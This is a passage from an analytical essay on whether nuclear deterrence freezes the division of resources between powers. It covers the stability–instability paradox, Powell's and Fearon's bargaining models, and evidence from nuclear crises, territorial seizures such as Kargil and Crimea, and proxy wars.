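This argument is weaker when growth depends on things outside a country's borders. Green quotes the political scientist Dale Copeland, who considers competition over resources and markets one of the few things that might still draw rational great powers into a military struggle. Closing a sea route or seizing a mine is a definite act that a state can threaten to respond to, unlike a rise in domestic productivity.

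The claim about growth does not depend on the claim about limited force. If every border clash carried such a high risk of nuclear war that nobody dared to start one, territory would stay where it was, but shares would still change if one economy grew faster. If both economies grew at the same rate, shares would hold steady until one side began taking small pieces of the other's territory or backing a proxy war against its allies. Christiano's argument requires that neither unequal growth nor limited force change the shares, so answering only one of the two claims is not enough to defend it.

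### The risk of escalation

Snyder was less sure of the paradox than many who cite him. After stating it, he added that "one could argue precisely the opposite," according to Arms Control Wonk. The main argument for the opposite is that nobody can be certain a limited conflict will stay limited.

Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance," the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, each trying to make the other give in. A threat to jump would be hard to believe because jumping would kill them both. But either climber can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip. Discussing a similar case, History News Network writes that chance divides a threat that otherwise seems indivisible.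 People may believe a threat to run some risk of disaster when they would not believe a threat to cause one.

Jervis relied on this argument, so he could state the paradox and still expect the status quo to last. He thought limited wars and major provocations remain dangerous even when both sides can retaliate, because escalation can happen although no one wants it. During the Cold War, some Western strategists concluded that even a slight risk of all-out war was enough to deter a conventional invasion of Western Europe. Kurita contrasts them with strategists who wanted the ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces and those who wanted options for fighting a limited nuclear war.

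Green asks why, if escalation would be irrational, the same irrationality does not also threaten peace in ordinary times. One answer is that the danger rises in a crisis, when leaders put forces on alert and military organizations carry out complicated procedures under pressure. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went ahead with a test of an intercontinental missile because it had already been planned. Leaders may have enough control to avoid starting a war but too little to make one safe.

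How small a seizure this kind of deterrence can prevent depends on how quickly the risk of ruin falls as seizures get smaller. In the earlier example, the province is worth a thousandth as much as avoiding ruin. If seizing it carries a 0.5% risk of ruin, the expected harm is five times the gain, and a rational challenger leaves it alone. Taking a tenth of the province is no better if it carries a tenth of the risk. But if it carries only a hundredth of the risk, the expected harm is half the gain, and the challenger can take the whole province in ten such steps at a total risk of about 0.05%.

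The defender must also be willing to run the risk. If the danger arises only when it resists, it faces the same 0.5% chance of ruin to keep one province, and would do better to give way. Stationing troops where they cannot avoid a clash can help by leaving the defender less choice about whether to resist. The stronger attachment to existing possessions that Jervis inferred from prospect theory can also help.

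The risk of escalation can also help the challenger. Kurita describes the political scientist S. Paul Kapur's argument about India and Pakistan, in which Pakistan, the weaker conventional power, is trying to change the status quo. Snyder's reasoning implies that Pakistan should be cautious, because India could answer a small attack with a large conventional one without much fear of nuclear war. Kapur argues that Pakistan can be bolder because a large conventional war might threaten its survival and lead it to use nuclear weapons, which gives India reason to hold back. This protection is limited, because a threat of nuclear war is not a believable response to a counterattack that only matches the original attack. Kurita therefore expects weaker challengers to prefer local probes, paramilitary forces and proxies.

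Escalation risk may therefore deter some small seizures and deter responses to others, but it does little to restrain economic growth. Building a factory does not put forces on alert or bring soldiers into contact, so it creates almost no risk of accidental war that a rival could use to discourage it.

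## The view that shares follow the power to threaten

A state that fears a war more than it values a province may give up the province to avoid fighting. On this view, a division of resources lasts only while it roughly matches what each side could expect from a war. When it doesn't, the side that would gain from fighting can demand more, and its rival will usually concede.

### Matching benefits to power

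Political scientists have long disagreed about whether war is more likely between two equally strong states or between a strong state and a weak one. Powell (1996) argued in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that the answer depends on what each state already has. A strong state has more to gain by fighting when it holds little of the territory than when it holds most of it. In his bargaining model, war is least likely when the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power.

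Unlike the states in Powell's guns-and-butter model, the two states in this one can trade territory to avoid a war. They take turns proposing how to divide it. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counterproposal, or attack. Both sides suffer losses in a war, and the winner takes all the territory. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the existing division. A risk-neutral state is dissatisfied if its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting, is greater than its present share. The two states can't both be dissatisfied, because there is only one territory to win and both would suffer losses from fighting.

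Suppose the small side holds 1% of the territory, would win a war half the time, and would lose the equivalent of 20% of the territory by fighting. War is worth 30% to it, far more than it has. If the large side knows all this, it offers exactly 30%, and the small side accepts. The large side's share falls from 99% to 70% without a battle. If it had fought instead, and lost as much by fighting as the small side, it would have expected only 30%.

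War breaks out in the model only when each state is unsure how much fighting would cost the other. In Powell's main example, each thinks the other's cost could be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory, with every amount equally likely. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but leaves less for the side making the offer. If the two sides are equally strong and war would cost the large side 60% of the territory's value, its best offer is 30% of the territory, with a 20% chance that the small side attacks anyway. If war would cost the large side 90%, it offers 45%, and the chance of an attack falls to 5%.

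To an observer who knows neither side's cost of fighting, the probability of war depends on the gap between a state's share and its chance of winning. For gaps of up to one-half, it equals the gap minus its square. If the shares of two equally strong states are divided 99 to 1, the gap is 0.49 and the chance of war is 25%. If the state with the larger share would win 90% of the time, the gap is 0.09 and the chance is about 8%. If it would win 99% of the time, the chance is zero. Powell thought this might help explain why statistical studies of power and war had contradicted each other, since they generally measured states' strength but not how much they already had.

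The same model can also produce the freeze that Jervis and Waltz expected. If the gap between power and shares is smaller than the smallest loss that either side might suffer by fighting, neither side is dissatisfied. Suppose both know that a war would inflict losses on each of them worth at least half the territory. Even a 99-to-1 division between equally strong states survives, because the state with the smaller share could expect to gain 49 points by fighting but would suffer losses worth at least 50. It cannot make a believable threat, so the other state offers nothing. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater, so mutual deterrence seems to break the link between power and shares that Powell's model was built to explain.

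That conclusion depends on Powell's assumption that any use of force to change the division leads directly to war. He contrasted this with an earlier model by Fearon, in which one state can seize a limited gain at once (a fait accompli), and the other must either accept the loss or start a war to reverse it.

### When gains bring more power

Powell also assumed that the terms of a deal do not affect either state's strength. But territory supplies soldiers, factories and positions to defend, so a state that gives some up today may be weaker tomorrow. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem and found that two conclusions that seem reasonable are, for the most part, wrong. One is that each side will refuse to give up anything, knowing where one concession could lead, so the status quo will be very secure. The other is that the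 prospect of endless demands will make war more attractive than any compromise.

In each period, State 1 sets a new division of the territory, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. State 1 holds a share *x* and would win a war with probability *p*(*x*). If State 2 resists a seizure at once, the previous division determines the odds, because State 1 has not had time to turn its gains into military strength. A period lasts roughly as long as that conversion takes, which might be a year or a decade. War eliminates the loser. The total amount of territory never changes, so the model leaves out economic growth.

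The discount factor, *δ*, is how much State 2 values something one period from now compared with having it today. The cost of war to State 2, *c*₂, is measured relative to what the whole territory yields in one period. With *δ* = 0.9 and *c*₂ = 0.2, owning the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the cost of war is about 2% of that.

In the simplest case, *p*(*x*) = *x*, so a state with 30% of the territory has a 30% chance of winning. Accepting a demand lets State 2 put off the cost of a war for one period, which is worth *c*₂(1 − *δ*) to it, so State 1 can take territory worth that much. Because State 2 loses the territory in every later period too, the amount State 1 can take is smaller by another factor of 1 − *δ*, which makes it *c*₂(1 − *δ*)². With these numbers it is 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. In the next period State 2 faces the same choice with slightly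 worse odds, and State 1 takes another fifth of a point.

This continues until State 2 is gone. State 1 has all the territory within 250 periods if it starts with half, and within 500 if it starts with 1%. The starting division affects only how long this takes. Fearon proved that no war occurs, because State 1 always does better by demanding the most its rival will accept than by fighting.

In the model, State 1 gains territory through salami tactics, even though fear of future demands makes State 2 more stubborn. If territory had no effect on military strength, State 1 could take two percentage points at once and then nothing more. When territory does affect strength, State 2 limits each loss to 0.2 points, but it loses that much every period and has given up the same two points after ten periods.

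The formula leaves out State 1's own cost of fighting because, once State 1 has acted, State 2 alone decides whether there is a war, based on its own losses. If war would ruin both sides equally, the advantage therefore goes to whichever side can act first and leave the other with the choice. Higher costs also speed up the process. If war costs State 2 more than 10, State 2 would rather lose everything without a fight, so State 1 can take the entire territory in a single demand.

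Real states don't always behave this way. Fearon mentions Finland and Poland, which fought much stronger neighbors in 1939. He suggests that small states may do this to build a reputation for resistance or because they hope other powers will help. He also considers leaders whose incentives differ from those of their citizens.

### Whether shares even out or tip over

A state's chance of winning, *p*, need not equal its share of resources, *x*. In Fearon's model, *p*(*x*) = ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*, kept between 0 and 1, where *b* measures how strongly the odds respond to a change in the division. Defense dominance here means that *b* is below 1, so small changes in resources have little effect on the odds, while offense dominance means that *b* is above 1 and small changes have a large effect. Two states with equal resources have even odds in both cases.

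For any *b* other than 1, there is one division at which State 1 neither demands nor concedes anything. State 1's share there is

1/2 + *c*₂(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *b*).

With the same values as before, this is 54% when *b* = 0.5 and 46% when *b* = 1.5. Under defense dominance the division is stable, so shares that start elsewhere move toward it. Under offense dominance it is a tipping point, so shares that start on either side move further away. The table shows State 1's share in four cases.

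| Periods | *b* = 0.5, starting at 1% | *b* = 0.5, starting at 99% | *b* = 1.5, starting at 42% | *b* = 1.5, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% | 40% | 52% |
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 54% | 54% | 24% | 68% |
| 100 | 54% | 54% | 2% | 100% |

If State 1 starts with 99% of the territory and *b* = 0.5, it has to make one concession after another to keep the peace, even though it makes all the offers. State 2 has only 1% of the territory but a 25.5% chance of winning a war. Fighting is therefore worth 2.35 to State 2 (25.5% of 10, minus the cost of war), while keeping its 1% forever is worth 0.1.

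The concessions stop because State 1's chance of winning a war falls only half as fast as its share of the territory, so it becomes more willing to fight as it gives up more. When State 1 holds 54% of the territory, it has a 52% chance of winning. State 2 then holds 46% and has a 48% chance, and that two-point gap is just small enough that a war would not be worth its cost. Powell associated peace with this match between benefits and power, but in Fearon's model power also shifts as State 1 concedes territory.

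When *b* = 1.5, each concession shifts the odds by more than it shifts the territory, so the side that concedes soon has to concede again, and by more. A state that starts at 50% ends with everything, while one that starts at 42% ends with 2%. The second state keeps that 2% because it makes the offers, and its rival would rather let it keep that share than fight a war to take it.

Neither version preserves a 99-to-1 division, but they depart from it by very different amounts. Under offense dominance, a side with 99% is certain to win a war. If it makes the offers, it takes the last 1% immediately. If the small side makes them, the division settles at 98 to 2. Either result would largely satisfy someone who wanted the large side to keep its influence. Under defense dominance, the large side loses almost half of all resources.

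This is a problem for anyone who hopes that mutual deterrence will protect a large majority. A secure retaliatory force lets a state with few resources hold off one with many, so many scholars have described nuclear weapons as creating defense dominance, at least among major powers. Fearon wrote that if they are right, his results imply pressure toward the breakup of existing states and federations. He expected periods of offense dominance to have the opposite effect, with small states disappearing into larger ones. Both were broad predictions, and he noted that a world of many states might behave differently from the two in his model.

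### Wars that neither side would fight

One state makes every offer in these examples, which seems to give it an unfair advantage. Fearon therefore looked for results that hold under almost any bargaining procedure in which each side can choose war in any period. He considered peaceful outcomes in which the division moves in only one direction. Under defense dominance, unless one side starts with very little, the division ends up in a middle zone where neither side would rather fight. Under offense dominance, if the division starts outside that zone, the weaker side is eliminated or nearly so.

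With *b* = 0.5 and a war cost of 0.2 for each side, the middle zone runs from 46% to 54%. It widens as war becomes more costly, running from 30% to 70% at a cost of 1 and from 10% to 90% at a cost of 2. At a cost of 2.45, it includes a 99-to-1 division. The small side still has a 25.5% chance of winning, but a war would cost it about a quarter of what owning everything forever is worth, which cancels out the expected gain.

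If the cost of war exceeds 2.5, neither side would fight over any division. Fearon's general result then no longer determines the shares, which depend instead on the bargaining procedure. A war that would do unacceptable harm to both sides surely belongs in this range. The idea of a "chance of winning" is also doubtful in such a war, since the winner in the model takes its rival's territory and enjoys it from then on. So the claim that shares follow power is best supported when war is harmful but still a usable option.

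The outcome depends heavily on the procedure for changing the division. If one side can change it and the other can only accept or fight, the first side can eventually take everything. If both sides make demands simultaneously, and incompatible demands lead to war, almost any sequence of divisions is possible as long as the changes are slow enough. Fearon conjectured that if both sides had to agree to a change, the existing division would stay the same, because the side that stood to lose could veto any proposal. The division also stays the same in Powell's model when neither side is dissatisfied.

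Whether mutual deterrence fixes shares therefore depends partly on whether a state can take something without its rival's consent and without automatically starting a war. Making war more terrible protects the existing division if every use of force means war, but helps the side that acts first if some uses of force do not.

A division can also stay fixed because the things in dispute cannot be split. Suppose *p*(*x*) = *x* and the territory consists of 20 equal provinces, each worth 5% of the total. With a war cost of 0.2, State 2 would rather fight than give up a province, because losing one forever would reduce its payoff by 0.5. State 1 prefers peace to war, so it doesn't demand a province. If it could demand a single village instead, State 2 would give it up. Indivisibility also protects State 2 less as war becomes more destructive, because State 2 will fight only for something worth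 more to it than the war cost.

When stakes are indivisible, war breaks out if one side is dissatisfied and the other will not give up a whole province to satisfy it. Fearon found that when both sides care enough about the future, this happens at moderate imbalances of power, while rough equality and extreme imbalance are both peaceful. A 99-to-1 division could therefore be peaceful, but only if the small side's chance of winning is too low for it to want to fight.

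War can also occur when a small concession would cause a sudden jump in military advantage. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria. A state that gave up such a position would have to rely on its rival not to use the advantage, and the rival cannot make a binding promise. The state may therefore prefer to fight while it still holds the position. The same problem arises if one more loss would leave a state's secure retaliatory force open to a disarming strike.

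### A minority that threatens destruction

In Fearon's model, the small side can extract concessions because it might win, but a side with no chance of winning might still be able to ruin everyone. Christiano considers this possibility under the heading of value-sensitive bargaining. A minority with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half. If the majority believes the threat, it is better off accepting half than losing everything.

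The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Suppose the minority irrevocably commits itself to carrying out the threat if the majority refuses. It gains 49 units if the majority gives way and loses its single unit if not, so the commitment is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of working. If the majority made the same commitment to get the minority's last unit, it would risk 99 units to gain one, so it would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

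Dividing the majority into 99 groups, as in the strategy-stealing argument, does not solve the problem. A group with one unit that cared only about its own holdings could make the same threat as the minority. But most people would not want to risk everyone else's future for a larger share, and an aligned AI working for them would presumably respect that. Such threats also cannot all succeed, since at most two groups can each receive half of everything. Bargaining power depends on how much each side minds destruction, so it can differ greatly between two groups with identical resources.

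The minority still has to make the majority believe its threat. Once the majority has refused, the minority would lose its one unit by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. In Powell's terms it is satisfied, since it prefers its small share to a war that leaves it with none. To be believed, it needs a way to bind itself in advance, or a process that might get out of control, like Schelling's cliff edge. An actor that did not value its own survival, or did not care whether anyone else survived, could make the threat believable more easily.

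A threat can shift shares even if the majority only partly believes it. Suppose the majority has 99 units and sees a 10% chance of destruction if it refuses. It would lose 9.9 units in expectation by refusing, so it should refuse to hand over half. But handing over nine units would be better than refusing, if doing so removed the danger. The minority would then have ten times as much as before. However, the minority can make the same threat again, so the majority has good reason to become known for never giving in. The majority's ability to retaliate is not much help, because the minority's threat already includes the minority's own destruction.

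### Evidence from nuclear crises

If shares follow the power to threaten, states with nuclear weapons should have had some success extracting concessions with them, since they have had decades to try. Statistical research is divided on whether they have, partly because the main studies compare different things.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) covers more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force and made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann expected this because they think a compellent threat works when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could punish the target without much harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquest because they destroy what the attacker wants to take, and using them to punish a state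 over a limited dispute would badly damage the attacker's interests too.

*Winning with the Bomb*, a 2009 study of international crises by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Even if this is correct, it doesn't show what happens when the target can retaliate in kind.

The most relevant study for mutual deterrence is Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises. The side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength and for how states came to be in a crisis. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake has an advantage. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which used the same number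 of pairings, the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

In Kroenig's explanation, superiority affects resolve because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one before it has to back down. Suppose both states value the issue in dispute at 1 unit, and a nuclear war would do 50 units of harm to the first and 100 to the second. The first can accept a risk of up to 2% and the second only 1%, so the second should back down sooner. The same calculation explains the defender's advantage in resolve, which comes from valuing the issue more rather than from suffering less in a war.

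How much superiority should matter therefore depends on how much harm the superior side could avoid. If both sides' forces are so secure that a war would do 99 units of harm to one and 100 to the other, their limits are 1.01% and 1%, and almost any difference in how much they care about the issue would outweigh that difference in limits. Kroenig's result is most surprising where mutual deterrence is strongest.

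Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's study and found that its main result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the variables and modeling the data. They think the original analysis greatly understates the uncertainty, and they find too little evidence to link nuclear superiority with success in bargaining. They instead emphasize having an assured second-strike capability. This would fit the theory of the nuclear revolution better, since two states that both have this capability would have no advantage over each other in that respect.

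With only 52 pairings, how a few cases are classified can matter a great deal. A Stimson Center commentary on a later book by Kroenig notes that he looks at many of the same cases as Sechser and Fuhrmann but interprets them differently. Its author thinks the argument depends on a few crises in which leaders took the greatest risks, and would leave out the disputes over Congo and Angola. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) gives a more general reason for the disagreement. Nuclear crises work in different ways, so superiority may help in some and not others, and an average will depend heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

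In an exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig (2013) treats winning as a matter of which state achieves its goals in a high-stakes crisis. A state that wants to keep what it already has can succeed by deterring its opponent, which would preserve the existing division. Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset contains only attempts to make a target do something. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse defenders of nuclear superiority of confusing these two kinds of coercion and treating weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe as if they could extract political concessions.

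The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a larger arsenal from the effect of defending the status quo. The United States, which had far more nuclear weapons, compelled the Soviet Union to remove missiles it had begun to install in Cuba. But the United States was also trying to restore the situation of a few months earlier, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Neither superpower gained any territory. Even a clear victory in a crisis of this kind is therefore weak evidence of whether a state can use nuclear threats to increase its share of the world's resources.

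The success rate of threats is also hard to interpret because states choose when to make them. Suppose a nuclear state wants something in each of 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the target sees the danger and quietly gives way. In the other 40, the targets are more stubborn, so the state makes explicit threats and succeeds in 10. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 25%, although the state got its way in 70% of the disputes. The success rate can also be biased upward if states make threats only when they expect them to work. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies do not deal adequately with this problem. Both Kroenig and Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to adjust for selection, so the debate is partly about whether their adjustments were good enough.

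Powell's point about measuring the status quo applies here too. If a nuclear state's share already reflects its power, its rivals have no reason to give it more, and new threats will tend to fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding could then be correct even if nuclear weapons had influenced the division earlier. Their evidence counts more strongly against the idea that a nuclear state can keep gaining concessions by repeating its threats. A better test of whether shares follow power would examine how a state's holdings change after a sudden shift in its ability to threaten others, such as when it or a rival first acquires nuclear weapons.

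## Evidence on small seizures and proxy wars

Rivals who are safe from all-out war could still take land from each other in small pieces or fight through local allies. Whether this changes the division of resources depends on the net result, not on how often it happens, and some clashes move no territory. Suppose two states have 100 border clashes, and the winner of each gains 0.01% of their combined territory. If one state wins every clash, its share rises by one percentage point. If each clash is a coin toss, most of the gains cancel out and the typical shift is about a tenth of a point.

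Most statistical research counts conflicts. It still matters here, because small conflicts can't shift the division if nuclear rivals don't have them.

### How often nuclear rivals fight

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states year by year to see whether nuclear weapons reduce the probability of war. When only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in less intense disputes. Rauchhaus saw this as support for the stability–instability paradox.

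Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disagreed with earlier work, which they noted implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using different statistical methods and data for 1945 to 2000, they found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They also found no significant difference in the likelihood of low-level conflict.

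An estimate that large usually points to a statistical problem called separation. If the data contain no wars between nuclear states, an ordinary regression pushes the estimated odds of such a war toward zero until the software stops, because the best-fitting estimate is that these wars are impossible. But an absence of wars is weaker evidence than such an estimate suggests. If each nuclear pair went to war once every 170 years on average, 500 yearly observations would still contain no wars about 5% of the time. Most pairs of states fight much less often than that, since they are far apart and have little to fight over. With so few nuclear pairs, the results can also depend on whether a researcher counts the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan as a war.

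Like Rauchhaus, Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one of two states had nuclear weapons, but they did not find more war. They think the low-level conflict increases because states expand their interests after acquiring the weapons, rather than because the weapons protect them when they attack stronger opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a 2023 reanalysis, disputes the increase itself, because Bell and Miller pooled all pairs of states in a single model, which may miss differences between pairs. With methods that allow for these differences, the emboldening effect is much less robust, while a deterrent effect remains.

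These studies mostly compare nuclear pairs with other pairs, but the paradox is about how secure the nuclear balance is. Kroenig and Trager tested their model on a new dataset that measures nuclear stability among nuclear-armed states. They found that stability was associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a militarized dispute (about ten and a half times as likely). This fits the paradox well, but a militarized dispute can be as minor as a threat or a show of force, so even a large increase in disputes may not change who controls any territory.

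Bailo and Goldsmith (2022) are much more skeptical in *Ignore the Paradox*. They cite their own comparison of cases from 1954 to 2010, in which only Kargil fitted the theory. They suspect that much of the paradox's reputation comes from this one conflict, and point out that experts on Kargil disagree about whether it is an example.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that results have been mixed because datasets overlooked indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. Nuclear weapons may not fully explain this, since most nuclear states also have worldwide interests and the money to back wars abroad. But the result suggests that rivalry between nuclear states continues largely in other countries, where a count of direct clashes would miss it.

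### Land grabs

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman compares a fait accompli to grabbing a rich man's wallet and betting that he won't attack to get it back. A fait accompli doesn't require a believable threat beforehand, although one helps in keeping the gain afterward.

States seem to prefer seizing territory to demanding it. In a 2017 article, Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat led another state to give up territory. This fits Schelling's claim that compellence, or using threats to make a rival act, is hard. A land grab avoids that difficulty by leaving the rival to decide whether to start a fight.

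Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but more recent ones tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. Because seizures of such places have not declined, Altman thinks the danger of war restrains states, rather than respect for borders. Many scholars had believed that conquest had almost ended by 1975 because states had come to accept a norm against changing borders by force.

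Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory*, as summarized by the New Books Network, extends the data to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, or between one and two a year worldwide. Miscalculated small seizures set off many of the wars after 1945. Island seizures have been safer. By 2018, Altman had counted 36 since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands had led to a war. No third country had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure in the previous hundred years.

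Some of the best-known seizures since 1970 varied widely in size and result. Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, an attempt to take a whole state, is included for comparison.

| Seizure | Approximate land area | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran takes the Tunb islands, 1971 | 12 km² | Held for more than 50 years |
| China takes the western Paracels from South Vietnam, 1974 | Under 10 km² | Held for more than 50 years |
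| Turkey takes northern Cyprus, 1974 | 3,400 km² | Held for more than 50 years |
| Argentina takes the Falklands, 1982 | 12,000 km² | Lost after ten weeks |
| Iraq takes Kuwait, 1990 | 18,000 km² | Lost after seven months |
| Russia takes Crimea, 2014 | 27,000 km² | Held for more than a decade |

Even Crimea is tiny on the scale that matters for the strategy-stealing argument. It has about 0.02% of the world's land, and before 2014 it produced about 0.01% of the world's output. A state would need to seize about 55 areas of that size to gain 1% of the world's land. If the territory in Fearon's simplest example were all the land in the world, each 0.2% slice would be about eleven times the size of Crimea.

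Small seizures might still add up to more if a state systematically pursued resources. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states have tried to seize it since 1945. States more often take territory "to be seen seizing it," often because of the career ambitions of military officers. A state seeking resources might choose better targets, but valuable land usually has people living on it and soldiers defending it, and both make a seizure likely to start a war.

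The sea is a partial exception. Under international law, an island can give its owner rights to the resources of the surrounding sea out to 200 nautical miles, but only if it can support human habitation or an economic life of its own. If no other coast is nearby, this area is about 430,000 km², however small the island. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that nothing in the Spratly Islands qualifies, but China rejected the ruling. It had already built artificial islands there, leaving its rivals to accept them or use force.

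Altman recommends stationing troops in vulnerable places as tripwires, citing West Berlin as a precedent, but warns that sending them can be a provocation. Japan, for instance, has no garrison on the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims. Altman considers this a serious weakness, but thinks Japan is losing its chance to correct it as China grows stronger. A rival's growth can therefore affect whether a state can protect a small territory, even if the rival seizes nothing.

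### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Few land grabs have set two nuclear powers against each other. As of 2018, Altman listed only two occasions when nuclear powers had fought. In March 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, an island of less than one square kilometer in the Ussuri River. China was by far the weaker nuclear power, having tested its first bomb less than five years before, and the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. The two governments opened talks that autumn. A 1991 border agreement gave the island to China.

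The other occasion was at Kargil in the winter of 1998–99, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts overlooking the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. This was close to an ideal fait accompli, because Indian troops had left the posts for the winter and nobody noticed the occupation for months.

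India discovered the intruders in May 1999 and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft. It lost 527 soldiers by its own count. It ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, even though this meant sending men up steep slopes against prepared positions. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw in early July under American pressure. India had recovered almost all the heights by the end of the month.

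Gerchicoff (2013) argues in *Restraining Kargil* that nuclear deterrence best explains why the 1999 Kargil conflict did not become a full-scale war. Supporters of the stability–instability paradox add that Pakistan's new nuclear weapons encouraged its generals to try the operation. This claim is harder to establish, because the two countries had fought over Kashmir in 1947–48 and 1965, before either had nuclear weapons. India had also carried out a similar operation in 1984, when it occupied the Siachen Glacier, which it still holds. Pakistan gained almost nothing in 1999, because India was able to reverse the seizure locally without threatening Pakistan's survival.

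*Threading the Needle* (2025) explains why a nuclear-armed state will rarely succeed in coercing another with conventional force. The challenger must hold back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, which makes winning harder. The target can add to this difficulty by adopting a nuclear posture that increases the risk of escalation from any conventional attack. This should favor the existing division of resources, although a state that can take an undefended place without fighting avoids much of the difficulty.

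China may have made a small seizure in 2020, when its troops moved into parts of Ladakh, a high desert region on the disputed border with India. In June, soldiers fought with clubs and stones, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. According to Indian press reports, India lost access to about 1,000 km², which is less than a thousandth of its territory and where almost nobody lives. Nuclear weapons did not stop China's advance, nor did they stop India from occupying heights of its own in response. A 2024 agreement restored some Indian patrols.

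In 2025, India and Pakistan fought again, and neither took any land. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said belonged to militant groups. Over the next few days, both sides attacked military targets with missiles and drones, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan before a ceasefire on May 10.

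India's use of force against Pakistan in 2025 was much bolder, in both weapons and targets, than what it had allowed itself in 1999. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the conflicts of 2025 show nuclear weapons changing from "guardians of the status quo" into something that encourages limited war. But four days of fighting left the Line of Control where it was. Both sides lost lives and equipment, but the losses were small compared with their economies.

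The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. This involved no fighting, but it may have mattered more for the division of resources than any other step India took. The treaty gives Pakistan most of the water in the Indus system's three western rivers, which carry about 80% of the system's flow. India didn't have the dams to hold back much of this water, so the immediate effect was limited. If it built them, it could take a large and lasting share of the water Pakistan's farms depend on. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, an attempt to extend deterrence to a resource India could take without crossing the border.

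### Proxy wars outside Europe

Backing a proxy can raise a state's share of resources even if the state gains none. Suppose two rivals have 100 units each, and one uses a single unit to arm local fighters, who make the other lose 10. The backer then has 99 of the remaining 189 units, or 52%. This works less well for a small side against a much larger one. A side with 1 unit against 99 would have to make its rival lose half its resources to raise its own share from 1% to 2%.

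Afghanistan was the Cold War's clearest case of a backer inflicting losses in this way. Soviet troops invaded in December 1979 to keep a communist government in power. Over the following decade, the United States spent roughly $3 billion arming and supporting the resistance, and Saudi Arabia contributed a similar amount. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. The CIA estimated that the war had cost the Soviet Union about 15 billion rubles by the end of 1986, which was well under 1% of Soviet output a year. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

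The United States had damaged its rival cheaply, but it did not gain a dependable ally. The government the Soviet Union left in Afghanistan lasted until 1992, a few months after Soviet aid ended. The groups that had fought it then fought each other, and the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996. The United States invaded in 2001 because the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda, which had carried out the September 11 attacks. When it left twenty years later, the Taliban were back in power. American aid in the 1980s was only one cause of this later war, but whatever influence it had bought did not last.

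In Vietnam, the United States sent its own army and bore a far larger cost than the Soviet Union and China, which supplied North Vietnam with weapons, fuel and food. The Congressional Research Service put American military spending on the war at $111 billion in the prices of the time. That spending peaked in 1968 at 2.3% of American output. More than 58,000 Americans died. China also sent North Vietnam around 320,000 soldiers over several years, mainly to operate air defenses and repair roads and railways.

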